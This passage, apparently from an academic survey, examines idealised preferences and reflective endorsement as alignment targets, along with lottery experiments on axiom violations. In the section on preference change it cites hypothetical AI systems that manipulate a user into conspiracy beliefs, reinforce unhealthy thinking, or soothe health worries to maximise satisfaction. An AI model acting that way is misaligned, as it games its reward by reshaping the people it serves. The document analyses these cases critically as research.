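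### Aspirations as a target for AI

Recent proposals for AI adopt only parts of this view. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should align AI with what people aspire to, because what people reward in the moment often works against those aspirations. For example, users say they want accuracy and honesty, but raters tend to reward agreement. Kazeev and Phan also list watching videos late at night among the choices that companies shape for profit, and deny that it reveals a preference for sleep deprivation.

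Kazeev and Phan propose a fixed "floor" for every AI system. The system should aim to solve the user's actual problem competently, within the limits of accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. It can adapt to different people's values above the floor but can't give up the floor to do so. In the case of the late nights, this would stop an assistant from claiming that lost sleep is harmless. It wouldn't settle whether the person should watch, because the user's goal determines what counts as success, and Kazeev and Phan accept that people may differ in choosing between legitimate goals.

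Kazeev and Phan agree with Yudkowsky in moving away from revealed preferences, but object that coherent extrapolated volition is "volitional all the way down". Its test of correctness is still what humanity would want, so nobody can apply it without solving the whole problem of extrapolation. It also protects honesty only to the extent that humanity would want it to. For example, exaggerating a treatment's benefits can lead patients to stick to it, and if idealised humanity approved of such lies, an AI that followed its wishes would lie to patients. Under the floor, the AI may choose its emphasis and timing, as an honest doctor would, but may not say anything it internally represents as false.

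The floor has a practical advantage because developers can test a system's accuracy today, but can't test a prediction about what people would want if better informed. Yet Kazeev and Phan partly justify the floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want, which is also a claim about idealised preferences. They also argue that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help with almost any goal, though they concede that this doesn't guarantee honesty in every case. If people would approve of some kindly lie after full reflection, the floor would still rule it out. Ruling it out is easier to defend as a precaution against bad predictions than as an account of what people value.

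They also call for research into systems that learn what people would prefer if they had accurate information about the consequences. This would idealise people's preferences in only one way, so it is a much more modest target than A+ or an extrapolated humanity.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI should support human flourishing without becoming paternalistic. It distinguishes a system that users have asked to keep their day-to-day choices consistent with their deeper goals from one that chooses or enforces those goals for them. Users who only want a system that follows instructions could have one. Under this approach, an assistant may remind someone to go to bed if they asked it to help them sleep more, but not because it predicts that a wiser version of them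 would have asked.

This relies on a real person's request instead of a prediction about an imaginary person, which makes mistakes easier to notice and correct. But the request may be ill-informed, and the people who would benefit most from help may never ask for it. As with the lock, the person may also tell the assistant at 11 p.m. to stop.

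## The view that reflection gives no single answer

Accounts of idealised preference assume that someone who learned the facts and thought clearly would want something in particular. Critics reply that the same person might want different things depending on how they learned the facts, and that nothing makes one of these conclusions the correct one. This problem differs from ordinary uncertainty, which a machine can reduce by gathering more evidence about what the person would conclude. If two equally good ways of reflecting lead the person to opposite conclusions, the machine has no single preference to satisfy, even if it predicts both conclusions perfectly.

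### The same facts in different forms

Brandt's test is whether a desire survives repeated, vivid thought about the relevant facts. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objected that the same facts can be presented in many ways, and that each may move a person differently. The person who stays up late could read that they lose 200 hours of sleep a year, watch a recording of themselves snapping at a colleague after a short night, or watch one of themselves at 11.30 p.m., laughing for the first time that day. All three are accurate, but they may lead the person to choose different bedtimes. *Constructive Alignment* cites the classic finding that people look more favourably on a medical treatment when they are told the chance of survival than when they are told the chance of death, even though the probabilities are identical.

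Brandt could exclude misleading presentations, such as a recording of the worst morning of the year, or ask the person to consider every accurate one. But he would still have to decide what order to present them in and how vivid to make each one. A bad morning is easier to film than the value of an hour when nobody wants anything from the person.

If someone would choose sleep after any accurate account of their late nights, it doesn't matter which account they are given. Velleman's objection is strongest when the options are closely matched, or when one is much easier to picture than the other.

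### When the order decides

Suppose the person is undecided about giving up their late nights and has two things to consider. Tired mornings count 1.2 in favour of sleep, and having an hour to themselves counts 1.0 in favour of watching video. Suppose also that once the person leans one way, anything on the other side counts half as much.

| Order of reflection | After the first consideration | After the second | Conclusion |
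|---|---|---|---|
| Tired mornings, then the free hour | 1.2 for sleep | 0.7 for sleep | Sleep, chosen 67% of the time |
| The free hour, then tired mornings | 1.0 for video | 0.4 for video | Video, chosen 60% of the time |

Reflecting again doesn't remove the difference. Someone who leans towards sleep gives tired mornings full weight and the free hour half, so sleep again leads by 0.7. Someone who leans towards video does the reverse, so video again leads by 0.4. Both conclusions are stable, even though the person knows the same facts in each case.

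A defender of idealised preferences can argue that the halving is a bias that clear thinking would remove. Without it, sleep leads by 0.2 in either order. The halving does seem to be a bias if the person merely stops listening after making up their mind. But it might also be reasonable. Someone who has decided that the late hour is the one part of the day that belongs to them may think it worth being tired for, and so mind the tiredness less. To tell a bias from a sensible adjustment, an analyst has to make a normative assumption about how considerations ought to combine.

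### Comparing very different lives

An adviser with full information would have to know what each possible life is like for the person living it. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this makes the approach unworkable. A written description may leave out what a life feels like. If the adviser experiences the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how the later ones feel. Someone who has spent years as a touring musician can't then discover what a convent is like for a nun who has never known anything else. Erasing the adviser's memory after each life would keep the experiences separate, but the adviser must eventually remember them all to compare them, and it isn't clear whose tastes they would use.

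The philosopher Connie Rosati raised a related difficulty in 1995. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her paper, choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity also means choosing which capacities to develop, whereas choosing liquorice ice cream over peach doesn't change a person's tastes. Fully appreciating either life normally requires being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they would have no personality of their own on which to base a preference.

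Norlin points out that Rosati doesn't prove such an adviser impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to problems. He also suggests a fallback, in which a person's good could depend on what they would want if they knew everything they are capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know. The adviser would then remain recognisably human. But the same person could learn different things by different routes, and nobody can follow all of them. Someone who enters the convent at eighteen, for example, can no longer learn some of what they could have learned on tour.

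Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reaches a similar limit from Railton's definition, on which a person's good is what their fully informed self would want them to want. The informed self can't reasonably want the person to have a desire that would be irrational for them, so the person must have a rational way to acquire any desire it recommends. It can therefore recommend only what it could support with information it could reliably convey. This makes its advice more useful to a real person, but the advice then depends on what that person can be brought to understand, and how.

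### Why defer to a self so changed

Rosati also asked why a person should care what their adviser wants, even if such an adviser could exist. In Norlin's example, someone who bluntly points out their friends' faults may have no idea how much this hurts. The adviser needs empathy to understand the hurt, and an adviser with empathy will want the person to be gentler. But a person without empathy may not care what the adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie merely because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of them would want it.

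*Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition that the goals used to judge a person's life shouldn't be completely alien to that person's own. Appealing to full information was supposed to satisfy this intuition, since the fully informed adviser starts out as the person. But the more the adviser has to change to understand everything, the less that starting point guarantees that the adviser's goals will still resemble the person's.

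In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals, or what they already hope to become, as part of what motivates them. If the blunt friend already wishes to be kinder, the adviser's wish for gentleness fits one of the friend's own aims. This works less well for someone who has no such ideal. It also doesn't help when a person has two conflicting ideals, such as kindness and frankness, and would develop whichever they happened to practise first.

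### Experiences that change the judge

Some choices change the preferences by which people later judge them. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) uses the example of having a first child. Paul argues that people can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for them, and that they may care about different things afterwards. Someone who decides by their present preferences ignores what they would care about as a parent, but relying on the parent's preferences assumes the change they are deciding whether to make.

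The later self doesn't always approve of the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and wish he weren't writing. Whichever life the assistant encourages, he will prefer the other one.

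Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to find out who they will become. That gives a prospective parent a reason to have a child, but it doesn't give a machine a reason to push someone else into parenthood or poetry. Most decisions are also less drastic. One late night leaves a person's tastes much as they were, so they can reasonably judge it the next day, though a decade of late nights might change those tastes.

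### Many ways to idealise

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to idealised preferences, imagines an extreme case in which a version of himself has full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. It can't explain the appeal to Carlsmith, beyond saying that it's a bit like happiness and that the machines probably aren't conscious. Carlsmith can create either that world or a field of happy puppies, and the being warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. The being grew out of Carlsmith's own mind by a process of learning, so the theory seems to imply that he should defer to it. But he can't tell whether it has understood something precious or gone wrong.

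Smaller cases raise the same doubt. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether full reflection includes reading it. People who have read the novel will see it as an insight, though others will see it as brainwashing. It might help to distrust any method of persuasion that would work for any message, but this test would reject people's love of their home town, since they would probably have loved another town if they had grown up there. It would also accept a novel that works only because of its content.

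Carlsmith considers several ways to pick out the right procedure and thinks they all have problems:

- The procedure could be the same for everyone, such as giving each person full information. This corrects factual mistakes, but it doesn't determine how to settle a conflict among a person's values.
- It could follow the person's present views about how to reflect. But those views may be vague, conflicting or uninformed, like the preferences they are supposed to correct.
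- It could follow the views that the person would hold after idealisation. This is circular, because someone must already have chosen a procedure to know what those views are.

One of Carlsmith's examples shows that requiring consistency doesn't determine which beliefs to keep. Giovanni believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that there is no moral difference between the two cases. Giving up any one of these beliefs would make the other two consistent. Carlsmith supposes that Giovanni would give up the third, but someone who gave up the second would be just as consistent and would owe much more to charity.

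Carlsmith examines the view that there is no independent truth about value for a reflection procedure to track, so one procedure can't be more accurate than another. He concludes that people can decide how much authority to give their hypothetical selves, but that the decision is theirs to make now. The decision would matter less if different procedures tended strongly enough to agree, and whether they do is an empirical question.

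### What defenders can keep

Defenders can accept that reflection leaves some questions open and use only the answers it does give. An analyst could rank one outcome above another when every reasonable way of reflecting ranks it higher, and leave the rest unranked, much as Bernheim and Rangel do with conflicting choices. Video and sleep would stay unranked in the example above. The analyst can rank fewer outcomes as more ways of reflecting are admitted, and a single bizarre one could leave almost everything unranked, so somebody has to decide which ways are reasonable.

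Requiring a large majority instead of unanimity avoids this fragility, and Yudkowsky's proposal to act where "spread" is low has a similar purpose. But the majority depends on which presentations the analyst includes. Suppose the person would choose sleep after reading a table of lost hours or watching a film of a tired morning, and video after watching a film of a pleasant evening. Two of the three presentations favour sleep. Adding four more films of pleasant evenings would make it five out of seven for video, without adding any new facts. Agreement is convincing when very different ways of reflecting lead to the same conclusion, as they might for deception or torture.

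A third reply is to let the person choose how to reflect. They might consult a friend, take a month to decide or refuse to read the novel. People with firm convictions have more to lose from an unfamiliar procedure, so they could choose a cautious one that moves in small steps and lets them stop at any point. Laukkonen and colleagues also leave the choice to users, but add that rejecting paternalism doesn't oblige a machine to satisfy every preference, however inappropriate.

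A person's choice of route for reflection can also vary with circumstances. A week ahead, they might ask for a stern account of tired mornings, but at 11 p.m. they might ask for none. Small steps can also take someone far from where they started, even if they approved of each one. Still, letting the person choose the route is the most useful reply for designing a machine, because it doesn't require reflection to have a unique result. The chosen route can make an outcome legitimate even if another route would have led to a different one, just as an election result can be legitimate even if another fair voting system would have produced a different winner.

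The objections apply most strongly to a machine that tries to maximise one idealised utility function, because it will treat an arbitrary choice of procedure as if it were the person's own preference. They are weaker against using endorsement as a standard for judging outcomes. A person may accept several outcomes after reflection, and a machine that avoids what they would reject under any reasonable procedure doesn't need a complete ranking of the rest.

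### When the machine shapes the person who reflects

These replies assume that the person's reflection is independent of the machine. Carroll and colleagues study what happens when it isn't. In their model, the machine's actions can change a person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and determines the reward they give to each event. They call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no course of action is best by the standards of every state the person could reach.

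In one example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He gives this a reward of −100 at first and 100 once he has changed. Suppose the machine shows him conspiracy theories three times in a row.

| Who judges the three steps | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 |

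A recommendation system that learns from clicks as they happen resembles the middle row. Carroll and colleagues show that over more than two steps, the best strategy by this measure is always to influence Bob, because his later enthusiasm outweighs his initial objection. The numbers alone are not evidence that anything has gone wrong, since they would fit equally well if Bob were a child who hated piano practice and grew to love it, a change many people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematics.

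Relying on the person's initial preferences also has dangers. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the machine learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. It then encourages those patterns, although he might have come to question them. They compare eight ways to define success when preferences change, and find that all of them either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. One cautious definition accepts an action only if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as good as doing nothing, which often leaves doing nothing as the only option.

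*Constructive Alignment* aims to govern such changes instead of ignoring them. Its measure of reflective endorsement uses the person's final preferences, and counts dissatisfaction as high if they would then prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. A system that only minimised this dissatisfaction could do so by improving the person's life or by making them easier to please. Carroll and colleagues give an example of the second, in which an assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction learns to soothe her worries about her health instead of encouraging her to eat well. In the end Alice is truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, although she would have been horrified by it at the start.

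*Constructive Alignment* doesn't propose to maximise final endorsement. The system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, and final dissatisfaction only has to stay below a limit. Other limits restrict how far the system may shift the person's preferences and forbid it to make their factual beliefs less accurate. But a limit on dissatisfaction can also favour changing the person. Suppose a user wants to sleep more, and a system considers two plans for the coming year, with these invented scores:

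| Plan | Final dissatisfaction (limit 1) | Influence on preferences (limit 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Remind the user to go to bed | 2 | 0 |
| Gradually make the user content with late nights | 0.5 | 7.8 |

The reminders don't change the user's preferences, and at the end of the year the user still wishes they had slept more. A limit on final dissatisfaction alone would rule out the reminders and allow the plan that changes the user's preferences. The limit on influence rules out that plan too. To measure influence, the system calculates how far the user's preferences are each month from where they would otherwise have been, and adds up the monthly distances. If the distance grows by 0.1 a month, the total for the year is 7.8. Since neither plan meets both limits, the designers would have to find a better plan or relax a limit.

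The influence score also depends on what the designers assume would otherwise have happened. If they compare the plan with an ordinary video service that would have made the user equally content with late nights, the score falls to zero and the plan passes. *Constructive Alignment* allows the comparison to vary with the context, and suggests a human tutor as one possible standard in education. It also accepts that designers shouldn't use no intervention as the standard for problems such as addiction, where leaving people alone may harm them. The limits can therefore restrain manipulation only after someone has decided which changes in a person are acceptable.

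### Standards for a role

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* examined 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and instead rely heavily on preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to align AI systems with standards suited to their social roles rather than with preferences. A system with a narrow task would follow the standards for that task, and a general assistant would aim to be a good assistant. The people with a stake in each system would negotiate its standards, which could differ from those of other systems.

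A good human assistant wouldn't start another episode at 11 p.m. without being asked, and wouldn't need to know whether the person would prefer video or sleep if better informed. This standard also applies to someone whose preferences have changed, because it describes how to treat people and doesn't require a score for every outcome. Carroll and colleagues lend this approach some support by observing that people generally manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count when a person changes.

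Reflection still matters when people have to agree on the standards. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. Stakeholders could agree on a rule for such requests, but they might do so in a hurry, or after hearing mainly from companies that sell food. If their actual agreement is all that counts, the rule stands even when it is ill-informed. Its authority depends on a form of reflective endorsement if it has to be a rule they would accept after a fair and informed discussion. This requires less than working out everything Alice would want on reflection, because people have to endorse only a rule for assistants, and they can revise it when they see how it works.

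### Richer models of values

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that a preference ordering records what someone chose but not why. The ordering is the same whether a person puts their career before their relationships out of ambition or under pressure from others. The paper also argues that corrections to preferences, such as assuming full information, rely on ideas about what is good for people that come from outside the theory of preferences. It proposes "thick" models, which represent people's values together with the reasons for them and their social meaning. If a user says they want to be healthy, an assistant might find out that they care about energy and joy in physical activity rather than living as long as possible.

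Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method in which people considered how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants discussed with a language model what they would pay attention to in deciding how to respond. Someone who began with an instruction from the Bible might, on reflection, attend to whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors with more experience of life. Participants then judged whether a person becomes wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation. Their judgements formed a graph, which the researchers used to identify the values the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

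This method avoids a single utility function, and because people actually reflect, nobody has to predict what an imaginary adviser would say. But it still relies on reflective endorsement. Edelman and colleagues distinguish durable values from passing wants by whether users "would endorse upon reflection" what the system attributes to them, and they separate growth from decline in a person's values in a similar way. They also warn that in a long conversation with an AI system, it becomes hard to tell preferences users would have reported on their own from suggestions they merely accepted. The same could happen in an interview led by a language model. The 89% figure shows that people found one process fair, but a different interviewer, or the same questions in another order, might have produced a different graph that people found just as fair.

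## Whether people correct their choices when shown a conflict

Economists have tested a small part of what people endorse on reflection by showing them that their choices conflict and letting them choose again. If people reject the conflicting choices, a utility function that fits those choices exactly includes what they consider mistakes. But an analyst who removes the conflict from the data misrepresents people who stand by their choices. Most of these experiments use lotteries, because economists have precise rules, called axioms, for choosing consistently between them. The results disagree, largely because researchers asked people to reconsider in different ways.

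### A loop of three lotteries

Transitivity is the axiom that someone who picks A over B and B over C should also pick A over C. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, show how a person might break it with these three lotteries, where a single random draw decides which column pays out:

| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
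| A | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| B | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| C | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates regret may pick lottery B over lottery A, because it would hurt to get €5 when B would have paid €14. They may pick lottery C over B to avoid getting €3 instead of €9, and A over C to avoid getting €9 instead of €24. These choices form a loop, so no set of utilities for the three lotteries can reproduce them. When Loomes and colleagues offered 100 people similar lotteries in 1991, 21% chose in exactly this pattern.

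A function that also takes the rejected lottery as an input can fit the loop exactly, but the fit is the same whether the person cares about regret or just lost track of their earlier choices.

### Arguing with people about an axiom

In 1968, MacCrimmon discussed several axioms with business executives for about half an hour and then let them revise their choices. Most choices followed the axioms, either from the start or after the discussion, but later researchers worried that he had unintentionally steered the executives.

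Slovic and Tversky (1974) instead gave people written arguments for and against the sure-thing principle, which says that if two gambles pay the same amount in some event, that amount shouldn't affect which gamble a person picks. Few people revised their choices, but there were only 29 subjects and the choices were hypothetical. Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, ran a similar test with 147 people and real payoffs, and many also kept choices that broke the principle. In an earlier version of their paper, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) add that systematic violations appeared only after people had read the arguments, so reflection seems to have moved these people away from the principle.

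### Choosing a rule before choosing a lottery

Nielsen and Rehbeck paid 110 people, mostly students, and offered them six axioms as rules for deciding between lotteries before any conflict arose. If someone accepted the transitivity rule and picked A over B and B over C, they would get A without choosing between A and C. On average, about 85% of people accepted each axiom.

To check that people weren't accepting whatever they saw, the researchers also offered "control axioms" that reversed the real ones. For example, one gave C rather than A to anyone who picked A over B and B over C. Only about 10% of people wanted a control axiom.

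Everyone then made 33 lottery choices. People who had accepted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, and people who had not accepted it broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. When someone broke an axiom they had accepted, the screen showed it next to their choices. They could change the choices, drop the axiom, do both or do nothing. They changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of violations, dropped the axiom in 13%, and left both unchanged in 37%.

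Fatigue may explain some of that 37%. In a version where it cost people $1 to choose for themselves, they accepted more rules and so faced more conflicts. They left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved, but 65% of their last ones.

The results varied widely between axioms. The last two columns show how often people changed their lottery choices to follow an axiom they had accepted but broken.

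| Axiom | What it requires | Changed to follow the axiom | Changed to follow its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Choose the same way when the same choice comes up again | 79% of 52 | 43% of 7 |
| Irrelevance of other options | Keep the same pick when an option you rejected disappears | 78% of 63 | 14% of 42 |
| Transitivity | Avoid loops | 66% of 41 | 0% of 22 |
| Branch independence | Keep the same pick when a prize that both lotteries share changes | 55% of 22 | 25% of 8 |
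| Independence | Keep the same pick when both lotteries are mixed with the same third one | 34% of 96 | 24% of 29 |
| Dominance | Pick the lottery with the better chance of reaching any given prize | 29% of 194 | 44% of 16 |

The overall figure of 47% therefore depends on which lotteries the researchers included. Without the dominance lotteries, it would be about 59%. Dominance was the most popular axiom, accepted by 90% of people. Few people would knowingly turn down a better chance of more money, so many of those who kept choices that violated dominance probably didn't see how it applied.

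Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data one axiom at a time. People were reliably more willing to revise their choices to follow the axiom than to follow its opposite for only two axioms, transitivity and the irrelevance of other options. The researchers then tested the second on 451 new participants online and confirmed the original results, though the effects were smaller. They suggest that people may not recognise violations of more complicated axioms even when someone points them out. The lack of a clear difference for the consistency axiom means little, however, because people revised as often for it as for any other axiom, and there were only seven violations of its opposite for comparison.

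### Reconsidering retirement choices

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices between investments that would determine how much they could spend each year in retirement. One plan offered a 50% chance of $150,000 a year, a 25% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000. The students compared such plans in two formats, once with the overall chances and once as a series of 50–50 gambles. They chose differently in the two formats about 26% of the time, even though the odds were identical.

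The researchers showed students pairs of conflicting choices and asked whether it made sense for the choices to differ. As a placebo, they also showed pairs that already agreed. The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later made their choices consistent in 46% of the conflicts, but changed only 1.9% of the placebos. Over the two sessions, inconsistencies between formats fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%, and loops fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

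One kind of conflict made up about 14% of students' choices at both the start and the end. Some students chose a different amount of risk for age 50 depending on whether they had turned down a safe investment at 35. Some of them may really care about the safe option they gave up.

Benjamin and colleagues also fitted a standard model of risk aversion to the choices. The variance of the model's random error fell by about 70% over the two sessions, but they found no systematic change in average risk aversion. The students' mistakes may therefore have been mostly noise. If so, a function fitted to their first choices would have captured their average attitude to risk fairly well. However, the model treats every departure from it as an error, and by a simpler count of the choices, students seemed to become slightly more willing to take risks.

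### Why another experiment found mostly intentional violations

Herweg and colleagues adapted Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment to give people more opportunity to reject an axiom. They tested 237 people on four axioms each, for a total of 948 cases. In 59% of these cases the person never broke the axiom, and in 16% their behaviour was hard to interpret. Of the remaining 240 cases, about 70% were intentional violations and 30% were mistakes.

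Nielsen and Rehbeck's control axioms may have made the real axioms look better by comparison. When Herweg and colleagues left the control axioms out, support for the real axioms averaged 61%, ranging from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence. But they also explained the axioms in more detail and used a different version of the consistency axiom, so the control axioms may not explain the whole difference between the two studies' results.

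The two teams also counted different people:

| What the person does | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the axiom, breaks it, then changes the lottery choice | Mistaken lottery choice | Mistake |
| Accepts the axiom, breaks it, then drops the axiom | Mistaken choice of axiom | Intentional violation |
| Accepts the axiom, breaks it, then changes nothing | Unresolved conflict | Unclear |
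| Rejects the axiom, breaks it, then changes nothing | No chance to revise | Intentional violation |

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 13% of violations led people to drop the axiom and 47% led them to change their choices. By Herweg and colleagues' definition, this means only about 22% of the clear violations were intentional. When Herweg and colleagues excluded people who had rejected the axiom at the start, the intentional share in their own results fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom. For transitivity, it fell from 73% to 43%.

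Herweg and colleagues' broader count is more relevant to an analyst who fits a utility function to everyone's choices, because it includes people who reject an axiom as well as those who accept it. But "intentional" may be too strong a word for some of the violations they count. In 29% of the intentional violations, the person had accepted the axiom but dropped it by the end. In the rest, the person had never accepted it. Some of the people who never accepted it surely had reasons, but someone who didn't understand the axiom might also reject it, make choices that violate it and leave those choices unchanged.

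The studies also differed in how they presented conflicts to people. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people each violation of an axiom separately and told them that their choices were inconsistent with it. Herweg and colleagues showed people all their choices for an axiom together, including those that followed it, and told them only what a "choice assistant" would have picked. Someone who saw that they had repeatedly broken an axiom could take that as a reason to reject the axiom.

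### When regret is visible

Herweg and colleagues also wanted people to see why they might break an axiom. In most of their sessions, the display showed what both lotteries would pay for each possible draw, as in this test of dominance:

| Lottery | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Each lottery has a 20% chance of paying €30. The first has a 42% chance of paying €9 and the second a 38% chance, so the first is better. But in the last column, the first pays nothing while the second pays €30.

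With displays like this, 52% of people broke dominance at least once in two problems. Another 112 people saw only a list of each lottery's prizes and their chances, and none of them broke dominance. The fuller display gives people a reason to pick the worse lottery, but also makes the worse lottery harder to spot, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference was due to regret.

The display doesn't explain why the two teams reached opposite conclusions. Even with the simple lists, clear violations were intentional in 83% of cases for transitivity, 71% for consistency and 87% for branch independence. Making regret visible affected how often people broke some axioms, but it wasn't why most of them stood by their choices.

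### Better informed or more compliant

People may revise a choice because they notice a mistake or because they think the experimenter expects them to. Benjamin and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design encouraged revisions of the second kind, because presenting a rule neatly implies that people should follow it, and participants saw no argument against doing so.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's follow-up partly supports this suspicion. They tested the independence axiom online with 500 people. When people broke the axiom after accepting it, they changed their lottery choices to fit it 31% of the time. They changed their choices just as often when they broke the opposite rule after accepting it. The two rules contradict each other, so at least some of these people were probably following whichever rule they were shown.

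The follow-up also included a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions with tempting wrong answers. People with below-average scores changed their lottery choices in 36% of conflicts and dropped the independence axiom in 17%. People with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% and dropped the axiom in 30%. The more reflective group revised towards the axiom less often, which suggests that doing so isn't simply a sign of careful thought. Still, relying on a rule is a sensible way to settle a close decision, and one participant wrote that the choices they switched were the ones they had found hardest to make.

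The retirement study offers some evidence that students didn't revise their choices merely to comply. They hardly ever changed the placebos, so being asked to reconsider wasn't enough to make them revise. When they resolved a conflict, they blamed an initial mistake 46% of the time and said they were trying to please the experimenters only about 1% of the time, although people may not notice or admit that motive. Another 38% of the time, they said answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take this to mean that the students came to understand their preferences better. But it could also mean that the questions gave them new preferences, in which case their first choices weren't mistakes at the time.

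A stronger test is whether people settle the same conflict the same way weeks later. Someone who only wants to appear consistent can remove a conflict by changing either choice, and might change a different one next time. The students' first choices matched across the two sessions 68.1% of the time, and their final choices matched 72.2% of the time. This suggests that some revisions brought students closer to a stable preference, but the gain of about four percentage points was much smaller than the fall in inconsistencies within each session.

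### Moral judgements that change over time

People also change their minds about more serious questions. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2026) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years they would gain, how long they had waited and how many children depended on them. The researchers analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session included 60 comparisons, and six of these came up twice in every session.

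On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison involved difficult trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session, and a person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some people came to rely on fewer features of the patients, while others seemed to vary at random.

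Suppose someone is asked to choose between the same two patients ten times over five sessions. They pick the first patient in all six answers from the first three sessions, then the second patient in all four answers from the last two. A utility function that ignores time fits a 60% chance of picking the first patient, which under the logit rule makes that patient's utility 0.41 higher. Someone who wavered at random throughout and picked the first patient six times would get the same function. But the first person may have changed their mind for good, in which case a machine using the function would favour the patient they now reject.

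A model that includes the date could fit a change in someone's choices, but it wouldn't show whether the choices changed because the person had thought harder or because they had grown tired of reading about patients. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second. They didn't show participants where their answers conflicted, so the study can't establish which changes people would have endorsed.

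### What lotteries can show about larger values

Consistency doesn't determine which choice to give up, as with Giovanni's three conflicting beliefs about charity. A person whose three choices form the loop described earlier can break it by reversing any one of them, and any of the lotteries could come first, depending on which choice they reverse.

The axioms are even less help to the person who picks video at 11 p.m. but sleep when choosing a week ahead. Always picking video and always picking sleep are both consistent. The two choices also happen at different times, so the person may have a good reason to treat them differently. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest using their method to test whether people want their choices to stay the same over time, but a person who accepts that rule still has to decide which choice to keep.

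Lotteries also leave out much of what makes larger decisions difficult. Few people have organised their lives around a preference between small gambles, so they can easily give it up. A person who reconsiders their late nights may have to admit that they neglected their health, or give up the only hour they have to themselves. They may resist a correction they would eventually accept, or agree to one in the laboratory and abandon it at home.

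The lottery experiments show that no single policy for cleaning data suits everyone. When shown that a choice they made conflicts with an axiom, some people call the choice a mistake, some reject the axiom, and many do neither. An analyst who corrects every violation therefore overrules people who stand by their choices, but correcting none leaves in mistakes that others would gladly fix.

### The experiment that would settle most

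The most useful experiment would combine the best features of these designs to study a conflict in people's own lives. Researchers could recruit people who stay up late watching videos but choose sleep when asked a week ahead. Each person would get a screen lock to set in advance and cancel at any time, so that both choices had real consequences.

The researchers would show all participants a record of their conflicting choices, whatever rules the participants claimed to follow. One randomly chosen group would see only the record. A second would also read the best case for going to bed, and a third would also read the best case for staying up. A fourth would see the record and an equally long text on an unrelated subject, to measure the effect of being asked to read and reconsider. Everyone could change their late-night choice, their week-ahead choice, both or neither. Two months later, a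 different team would observe the same people's choices late at night and a week ahead, and ask whether they still accepted their revisions.

If most people in every group made the same revision and kept to it, that would be good evidence that the original choice was a mistake by their own standard. If the second group moved towards sleep and the third towards video, the revisions would depend on which argument people had read. If most people understood the conflict but kept both choices, an analyst who deleted either choice would misrepresent them.

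## Whether systems that optimise for behaviour produce outcomes people reject

The lottery experiments concerned choices that people had already made. A machine that maximises a function fitted to behaviour also searches for new options that score higher, such as a post that people can't resist answering. People might endorse most of their past choices and still reject the new options the machine finds.

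### How picking the highest score can enlarge a mismatch

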